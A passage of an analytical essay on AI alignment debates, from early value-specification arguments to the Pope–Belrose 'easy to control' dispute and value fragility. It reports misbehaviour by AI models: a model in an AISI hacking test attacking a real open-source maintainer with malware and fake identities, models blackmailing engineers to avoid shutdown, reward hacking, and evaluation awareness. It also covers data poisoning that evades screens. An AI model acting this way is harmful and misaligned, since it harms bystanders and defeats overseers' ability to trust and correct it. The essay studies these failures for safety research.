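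In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn human values from examples, much as Goertzel hoped to teach them through daily interaction. Machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and builders would then make this happiness the goal of more powerful machines. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The training examples would contain plenty of smiling people but no molecular smileys, so they couldn't determine whether a molecular smiley counts as happiness. Hibbard thought this absurd, since a machine cleverer than us could surely tell a tiny picture from a happy person.

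### Loosemore's nanny and Bensinger's genie

Loosemore developed a similar complaint into a full argument, first in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* (2012) and then in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI that is told to make people happy, so it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and reward. Loosemore argues that an AI clever enough to overpower the human race must know that "happy" was shorthand, that fallible people wrote the instruction, and that those people are now begging it to stop. A sensible system would take this as a sign that its own reasoning had gone wrong. A system that ignored such signs would presumably ignore them in other matters too, and would never become competent enough to be dangerous.

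Loosemore called the hidden assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, meaning that the AI trusts its reasoning engine over any amount of contrary evidence. He thought this might describe a machine built on strict logic, but not the kind he favoured, in which many weak constraints determine the machine's conclusions as well as its motives.

Rob Bensinger's *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) quotes Loosemore and opens with a parody of the argument. In the parody, an AI that misunderstands a wish is too stupid to be a superintelligence, and one that understands the wish will grant it properly, so we only need to tell it to be friendly. Bensinger answers that the AI may understand exactly what we meant and still have other aims. The programmers' intentions are one more fact about the world, and they will affect the AI's choices only if its goals refer to them. People, for example,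 know roughly why evolution gave them sexual desire, but they use contraception anyway.

This defeats the last step of Loosemore's argument. A nanny that disregards its makers' intent hasn't made a factual mistake, so we can't infer that it will make factual mistakes elsewhere. But Bensinger's reply works best for a machine whose goal is a separate piece of code that the rest of the mind serves. Loosemore was describing a machine that keeps revising its idea of its goal using everything else it knows, and language models are a little closer to that. Their instructions come in ordinary English, and they can't follow them without working out what the user meant. If you ask one how to make your grandmother happy, it will probably suggest a visit. Loosemore's prediction was therefore pretty good for everyday requests. But the models behave this way because of how developers trained them, and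 his argument was supposed to hold for any machine intelligent enough to be a threat.

Bensinger also considers the proposal to tell a young AI to become friendly once it can understand what friendliness is. He objects that the builders have to turn this instruction into code before the AI can understand it, and that they don't know how to pick out friendliness precisely enough to do so. By the time the AI could help, it may be too powerful to correct and may not want to change. So his argument that an AI could understand human values without caring about them depends partly on the complexity of value.

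### What language models changed

In practice, language models learned a good deal about human morality while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain, and nobody had to write that morality down. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's judgements of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The model may have seen some of the scenarios in training, and averages don't show where people disagree. Still, an Outcome Pump with GPT-3.5 attached would have recognised that a gas explosion is not an acceptable way to get your mother out of the building.

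Kolmogorov complexity gives a neat way to describe the change. Let $V$ stand for human values and $M$ for a trained model, and let $K(V \mid M)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $V$ when it can consult $M$. Then, roughly,

$$K(V) \leq K(M) + K(V \mid M)$$

Human values are as complex as ever, so $K(V)$ hasn't changed. But the model $M$ now contains much of the detail, so what a developer still has to supply, $K(V \mid M)$, may be small. At best, it is about as long as the question "Would a decent person approve of this?" The model's answer to that question could still differ from $V$ in cases that nobody has written about.

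Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that people at MIRI should have become somewhat more hopeful because of this. MIRI's writers had treated finding a function that people could use to evaluate any outcome as a major part of the problem. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, because it judged outcomes about as well as most people do and gave its judgments to anyone who asked. An AI that only understands our values privately doesn't provide such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. He didn't accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand us.

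Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting human values into an AI's preferences is different from getting them into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need them, but they wouldn't bring it much closer to working. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the argument Yudkowsky was rebutting. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand.

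The early texts support Yudkowsky on whether a superintelligence would understand us. Bensinger's title alone shows this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that an AI carrying out a monstrous plan to make us happy may well know that we meant something else. In the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Nate Soares likewise warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. It's hard to find anyone at MIRI who predicted that a very capable AI would be confused about basic human preferences.

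But the claim that the difficulty was always about motivation leaves out these writers' arguments that human values are hard to specify. The 2007 essay is about how much a person would have to specify, and it can hardly be about a mind that understands and doesn't care, because the Outcome Pump has no mind. *Magical Categories* concerns examples that fail to pin down the intended concept, and Bensinger says outright that builders can't pinpoint friendliness in advance. These writers thought it would be hard to give an AI our values both because nobody had a description to install and because nobody knew how to install one. Language models have largely supplied the description for ordinary situations. Barnett is right to count that as progress on something MIRI considered hard, although it doesn't make a machine care, as Yudkowsky correctly says. The perpetual motion comparison assumes that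 installing the values is close to impossible, which was the point in dispute.

A description of human values that is good enough for answering people's questions may also be too weak to serve as a goal. A powerful optimiser would search for whatever GPT-4 rates as morally best, and some of what it found would probably be things that GPT-4 rates too highly, like Hibbard's smiley faces.

### An attack on a stranger

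Bensinger's genie was hypothetical, but in July 2026 a real model's conduct did not match its moral judgement during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model was Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the Mythos model of April 2026. Its task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an AI has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

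Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was normal in its tests then. The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's findings, describes the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended way into the network off limits, so succeeding legitimately was very difficult and perhaps impossible. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then detected a test machine contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to plant malware in a GitHub project so that the machine might download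 it. The project's human developers had no connection with the test. Mythos 5 opened an account through an anonymity network, submitted the malicious code, and emailed the developers while posing as a human user. After an outsider warned the developers about other code Mythos 5 had uploaded, it invented a second person to vouch for its submission. The developers never accepted the code, and the run ended when Mythos 5 used up its text allowance.

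The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the incident unsurprising, given that the model had a hacking task, an open internet connection and disabled filters. Those conditions explain how the model could carry out the attack. But Mythos 5 also described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". If the attack had resulted only from a mistaken belief that they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

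Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary, because the full record won't fit in its memory. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer (the developer in charge of the project) was a real human unrelated to the test, and that the internet was real. They either let Mythos 5 continue from each edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another AI model simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

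After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is concerning, as the researchers say. But the instruction prevented an attack in the other 22, while 16 pieces of information about a stranger's interests had not prevented any. Mythos 5 was apparently influenced a fair amount by being told not to do something and very little by the reason for not doing it.

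### Does the genie need an excuse?

This is close to what Bensinger described, except that Mythos 5 kept persuading itself that people weren't real, which a genie that didn't care about them would have no need to do. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so its owner must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. It also sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was synthetic, although the year really was 2026.

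The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task acceptably.

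The excuses could mean that Mythos 5 cared somewhat about harming people, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain away. A desperate professional, the character that the Cosmos Institute saw in the earlier Mythos, would make excuses too. But the researchers suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that allowed a task to continue, whether or not it was sound. They say their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training. Often the models made no excuse at all, and only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

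Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic replayed the original run from various points, also without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" explains this.

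These results fit with AISI's if timing matters. AISI supplied its information when the model had made a plan and was about to act on it, while Anthropic's most effective edit came before the attack began. The edit was also in the model's own voice, so the model, which was trained to continue text, may simply have continued in the same more scrupulous tone. Either way, a model completely indifferent to harm wouldn't have gone from 83% to 13% after a reminder. It seems that the model's knowledge about harm could affect its plans, but only if it came up early enough.

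Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model direct this kind of social engineering at real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that August, had already identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as problems in its models, alongside failures of operational security. It also said the safeguards on its released models would have flagged the attack at once.

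A single case like this is enough to show that a model which correctly describes an act as harmful won't always refrain from it. Anyone who cites a model's good moral answers as evidence of good motives has to account for such cases. The case is much weaker evidence about what Mythos 5 wants. The researchers think its most likely motive was completing the task it had been set, rather than a secret plan of its own, and they had to rely on the model's answers and written reasoning, which they couldn't verify. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison said that it would, but often attacked in separate runs that started from the same summaries. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear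 in three.

We also can't estimate from one case how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from internal tests and training, for other cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found four, all in hacking exercises where the model had been told it had no internet access, and nothing else as serious. This suggests such incidents are rare, but the search didn't cover AISI's test, and many transcripts came from tasks where a model had little opportunity to attack anyone.

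### Better behaviour, or better guesses?

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Each exercise started with a summary of failed attempts and offered the chance to attack an outsider through the software that the target used.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
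|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

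GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but this was mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

Anthropic's models improved a great deal after Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny reports that when the company repeated its replays with newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, none started the attack more than 13% of the time. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra attacked more often than its predecessors and created fake identities to deceive developers.

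The newer Anthropic models are also better at noticing when their values are being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of its runs, and its successors did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models have learned to care about strangers or only to recognise the kind of test in which attacking a stranger counts against them. The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's published tests, in which awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audits of the later Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for the three models before it. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

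GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave better when it believes other people are real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers count such attacks as evidence of a problem, because models also say they are in a simulation when they aren't. Mythos 5 did so while it was emailing real developers, and OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real.

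## How far can developers steer what a model becomes?

The sharp drop in simulated attacks after Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic can greatly change its models' behaviour within months, even if nobody can say what changed inside them. The old reply was that builders don't reliably get the mind they intend. Deep learning has made it much easier for them to get a particular behaviour, but it has also made it harder to know what sort of mind is producing that behaviour.

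### Parts that nobody designed

If the kind of AI that Goertzel or the Singularity Institute had in mind had misbehaved, its engineers could at least have read its goal in the source code. A language model has no line of code that states its goal, and its developers don't know why most of its parameters have the values they do.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes writes that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly soon, but that explaining satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work. One commenter expected researchers to have good tools for such questions in less than ten years. Lindsey and colleagues have since traced some answers step by step, but only for a minority of the prompts they tried.

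This part of the old reply is therefore stronger than it was in 2008, when people feared that builders would choose the wrong goal or write it down badly. Today's developers don't write down a goal at all, and they can't look up which goal their model ended up with.

### The case for easy control

Pope and Belrose draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which Byrnes quotes, starts from how people raise children. Parents can't see or edit a child's brain, so they set an example and reward or punish behaviour. Children occasionally do the opposite of what they're taught just to rebel, but most people grow up reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture. Pope and Belrose reason that if such crude tools work this well, precise ones should work far better.

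Developers can read and change every parameter in a network, and a standard calculation shows which way to adjust each one to make a desired output more likely. They choose all of the model's input. They can also erase its memory of an experiment and repeat the experiment under slightly different conditions as often as they like, which no psychologist can do with a person. Pope and Belrose write that for AI, "we are the innate reward system," meaning that developers decide what gets rewarded, whereas in humans evolution fixed the innate circuits that determine what feels rewarding.

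They also address the fear that a model might hide a plot from its trainers. They argue that the circuitry for plotting would not improve performance in training, so gradient descent would break it up and reuse it for something that did. They expect us to keep this advantage even after AI surpasses us, because each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next.

In a comment under Soares (2023), *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope clarified that he and Belrose think human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions. They therefore expect networks to become aligned well before becoming capable enough to destroy civilisation.

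### Control over what?

Soares had objected that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding what goes on in it. He also thought researchers who learned how networks work would probably see how to make them more capable before they saw how to align them. Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. He said that he and Belrose used "white boxes" to mean that developers can optimise networks directly, even without understanding how they work inside.

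That clears up the misreading, but it concedes a good deal to the old reply. A developer who steers without understanding has to judge the result mostly by watching what the model does. One step of gradient descent shows why this matters:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest. The step can alter any parameter, as Pope and Belrose say. But $L$ depends only on what the network outputs on its training examples. If an honest network and a deceptive one give the same outputs on all of these examples, they have the same loss, and the formula does not push the network from one towards the other.

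Sam Marks, who later co-wrote Anthropic's essay on personas, raised a related worry in a comment under Byrnes's post. He agreed with Pope and Belrose on many points, including that developers have real advantages over parents and that AI should have little trouble imitating human value judgements. He was less sure that developers would steer models in the right direction, because they reward outputs that look good to an evaluator. If a subtle error earns a higher score than honest work, even developers with exact control over every parameter will produce a model that is very good at making such errors. Human values being easy to learn won't prevent this, because training rewards something else.

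Marks also described a case in which the signal looks perfect. A model has learned in pretraining that a thumbs-up button determines its reward, and in every training example so far, people pressed the button exactly when they were happy. The model could come to value either people's happiness or the pressing of the button. Both are simple ideas for a system that knows a lot about the world, and Marks thought it wasn't obvious which the model would come to value. He added that such problems might appear suddenly, because training rewards tricking an overseer only once a model is clever enough to succeed.

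Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, questioned whether each generation of AI can control the next. This works if each generation really is aligned and can pass its alignment on. But developers might achieve only a weaker kind of control, using monitoring and other safeguards to prevent serious damage. In that case, every model smarter than us could behave well until its work became too hard for people to check. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose.

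Byrnes argues against the comparison with children. He thinks most children turn out kind because evolution gave them the drives for it, and that crediting their parents for this is almost as absurd as crediting them for the child's four-chambered heart. He estimates that the drives behind compassion would fit into a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows how to write that code. If he is right, we can learn little from the success of ordinary parenting about what training can do to a machine that lacks those drives.

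He also thinks the essay applies only to AI trained much like the language models of 2023. A person can lie in bed thinking about string theory, work out something important, and be slightly changed by it. An AI that learned continually like this would keep changing after its developers had tested it, and they couldn't control what it thinks by controlling what it reads. Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. She replied that developers could let the AI learn during the tests too, and could interrupt its reasoning or restore an earlier version whenever they liked. In reply to another commenter, Byrnes argued that future AIs will never stop working things out, in countless different jobs, so we should compare them to a person whose values change over years. Belrose's methods should catch many such changes, but only in situations that somebody thinks to test.

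### Gazelles, ice cream and squirrels

The best-known argument that developers don't get the mind they intend is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, so in a loose sense it "trained" them for that single goal. Yet once humans were intelligent enough, they invented contraception. Yudkowsky's other example is ice cream. Our ancestors evolved to want honey, ripe fruit and cooked gazelle, and ice cream combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything they could have found. He concludes that optimising a mind for one goal can produce a mind with different goals.

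Soares uses the analogy to argue against taking comfort in how well current models behave. He compares this to training squirrels to reproduce, seeing them do so happily, and concluding that they wouldn't invent birth control if they became smarter.

Pope thinks the analogy has almost no bearing on AI. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he separates three levels of any learner:

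| Level | In a person | In a language model | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up of the learning process | Genes | Training code | Evolution, or engineers |
| What the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters | Experience, or gradient descent |
| What is active at the moment | Firing of brain cells | Activations | The current situation |

Evolution acts on the top level. It shaped how we learn and what we find rewarding, but our values are mostly in the middle level, and each generation has to learn them again. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its body before take-off. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the middle level.

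Ice cream then looks much less mysterious. When a modern person eats it, their reward circuits respond and they want more. Ancient hunters who liked gazelle and modern people who like ice cream are the results of two separate training runs with different rewards. Neither shows a mind learning one thing in training and doing another afterwards, which is what people fear from AI. Pope concludes, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He explains contraception by the fact that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't select for people who valued it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

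This defeats the simple version of the analogy, and Marks also considers evolution a misleading guide to many parts of the problem. But Pope's account of ice cream still involves rewarding something the process wasn't "for". Developers do this whenever a grader approves a bad answer. Pope admits that this isn't easy to avoid, since the rewards often come from another trained network, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards. Having the right concept may not be enough either, because the model in Marks's example has a good concept of human happiness and an equally good one of the button.

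Pope treats it as common knowledge that a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things in future, but he doesn't explain what counts as similar for a network. Betley's models were trained only to write insecure code, yet they also expressed a desire to take over the world. Much of the research since 2023 has examined how far training on one behavior changes others, and in which direction.

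### Stories about good machines

One way to steer a model is to change the text about AI that it is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a team led by Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion words or word fragments. The first got ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the team removed most documents about AI, along with stories about other sinister non-human minds. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

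The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make that successor either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The researchers took another 1,503 from textbooks, with no matching documents, to test whether what the models had learned carried over to them.

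| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the 51% doesn't show a preference for misconduct. The good stories had a much clearer effect, and it persisted after post-training. When all four models had received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The added stories lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2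 to 4 percentage points.

These questions measure which option a model predicts an AI assistant would pick from a menu. A model trained on millions of documents in which AIs decline to seize power can certainly identify the right answer, but identifying it is easier than acting on it. Tice and colleagues say that their models were too small to test on realistic tasks. Some results were also hard to explain. After post-training, the model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model, perhaps because a model that already represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train out of it. In further tests, stories of AIs behaving well did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

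### Examples or reasons

Anthropic has since tried similar methods on models that people use. In 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, its models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Agents have done comparable things outside tests. Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that offered code to a free software project and, when a maintainer rejected the code, published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind.

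In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the blackmail to Claude's safety training, which at the time had consisted almost entirely of chat. They concluded that when the model had to act through software tools instead, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

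Three tests measured how often Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, commit sabotage or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct across the tests only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the assistant's answers to discuss the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

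A much smaller set of quite different conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, did equally well. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants. Reasons seem to have a large effect in training, although they had little effect when supplied in the middle of a task in AISI's experiments on Mythos 5.

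The researchers also tested models in situations unlike the training examples. Training on close copies of the test produced good test scores but no improvement on a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it.

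Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19% without showing the model anything like the test. These results are impressive for such indirect methods, but Mythos 5 had presumably received this kind of training before it attacked strangers in July 2026, since the work was published that May and Anthropic says its models since Opus 4.5 have benefited from it.

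### The same answers to a different request

What a model learns from an answer also depends on the request that came before it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to simple maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began answering everything in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then trained it again on the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without the instruction, the model then answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

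This is probably because training changes a model most when the model gives the text a low probability. For a word with probability $p$, a training step pushes up the word's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% after a question in English, $1-p$ is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, $1-p$ falls to 0.05, and the model learns little more about speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still learns those.

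Tan and colleagues then used the method against emergent misalignment, with three sets of training examples. One contained insecure code. Another contained reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The third showed only odd taste, such as an assistant whose favourite music is out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 more hostile in unrelated conversations. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples largely prevented the hostility, although the model still learned to write insecure code. According to the persona theory, the line works for the same reason that insecure code doesn't cause wider misalignment when the user asks for it. A control instruction with similar wording but no mention of the flaws in the code had no such effect.

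In 2023, Marks worried that developers would reward the wrong things by mistake. He also co-wrote *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same main title that applies the idea to this problem. If some of the programs in the training data cheat by passing only the tests supplied, developers can change the requests to ask for exactly that. In four settings, models trained this way picked up less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the skills. Nobody has to find the bad examples, but someone does have to guess what kind of misbehaviour the data might contain.

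The bad behaviour may also remain in the model and reappear when a prompt triggers it. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad hostility in a model they had protected. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests this problem with models trained on harmless-looking personal details that happen to fit Adolf Hitler. Models trained with one version of the protective instruction never identified as Hitler in ordinary use, but did so 90% of the time when the prompt included the instruction again. Models trained with another version gave misaligned answers to a standard set of questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% without protection. Some harmless-sounding instructions raised the rate considerably, including one to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character. A developer who tested such a model without these instructions could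 easily conclude that it was safe.

### Cats in the numbers

Pope and Belrose rely heavily on the fact that developers control all the data. That control is less useful if people can't tell what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an odd example, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model on the numbers. The numbers don't refer to cats, but the second model sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal and make cat puns. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models and in some smaller open ones.

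The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is correct, developers may be able to avoid the problem by using a different training method. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works. Even so, a person who read every line of those numbers would have found nothing to remove.

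### Who else can steer?

A model that is easy to steer well also seems easy to steer badly, because both kinds of steering depend on the network drawing broad conclusions from narrow evidence. Training on many stories about admirable machines can improve a model's conduct in situations the stories never mention, and training on insecure code can make it behave badly far outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why the bad behavior spreads. They could train a network to misbehave in only one area, but they had to add a special penalty to the loss. General misalignment fits the training examples better and is more robust to small disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it. This inductive bias works against developers, whereas Pope and Belrose had hoped that such biases would mostly help them.

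Accidents of this kind are a problem even for careful companies, since few people would think to screen training data for bad taste in music. They may also get worse as models improve. In Qureshi (2026), a summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans of the research group TruthfulAI says that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones. But if somebody notices the damage, it can be quick to repair, sometimes with only a few hundred harmless examples.

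Deliberate sabotage is harder to notice. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, on the researchers' instructions, wrote training data that passed a screen similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned. Claude could test its attempts against the screen, which an outside attacker might not be able to do, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The researchers suggest using such data to build better screens.

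AI can do the same kind of work for the defence. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents, working as researchers, had found training methods that reduced ten common failures such as deception and flattery. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is some of the best evidence so far for Pope and Belrose's hope that each generation of AI can help control the next. But Anthropic cautions that its tests only approximate real-world misconduct, and it didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

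Pope and Belrose argue that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, are a way of controlling an AI rather than evidence that AI is hard to control. Marks found this baffling, since a developer who wanted a model never to make racist remarks has failed if a user can get them with a little pressure. Pope and Belrose are right that a person controls the model throughout, but in a jailbreak that person is the user, not the developer.

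This is also why Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if control turned out to be technically easy. Some people will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, and better steering would help them too. Some will want to win a war or make a fortune, others will think it wrong to build minds with no aims of their own, and a few will just want to see what happens.

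## Is being nearly human enough to make a model safe?

Suppose that everyone who steers an AI wants a decent one and mostly succeeds, producing something close to a good human mind but wrong in some respect. According to the thesis of value fragility, that error could still ruin everything. This old reply is the most awkward one for people who expect AI to resemble us, because it applies even if they are right about the resemblance.

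### A mind that never gets bored

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it comes from a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards we use to revise our morals.) He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it could reach.

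Yudkowsky describes two other minds, each with a part missing. One wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friend. The other makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He says he isn't sure the second mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that our kind of boredom is a quirk of evolution, so a superintelligence might not see endless repetition as pointless. Any learner has to explore for a while to find out what works, but most minds that maximise something would explore only as long as it helped, and then repeat the best option they had found.

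Yudkowsky limits the thesis by saying that only some losses would destroy all value. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same year, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities that would be worst to lose. If aliens had evolved only those three, he writes, we might even want to be friends with them.

Whether losing one value means losing everything depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter, and a powerful optimiser divides ten units of resources among them, giving $x_1$ to the first, $x_2$ to the second and so on. Here are two possible measures of how good the result is:

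$$V_{\text{sum}} = \sqrt{x_1} + \dots + \sqrt{x_{10}} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{product}} = x_1 \times \dots \times x_{10}$$

An optimiser that accounts for all ten gives each of them one unit, which scores 10 on the sum and 1 on the product. An optimiser that omits the tenth splits the units among the other nine. The sum then drops only to about 9.5, but the product drops to zero. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because consciousness does seem to work like a factor in a product. A pleasure that nobody feels is worth nothing, however much of it there is. Music is probably more like a term in a sum.

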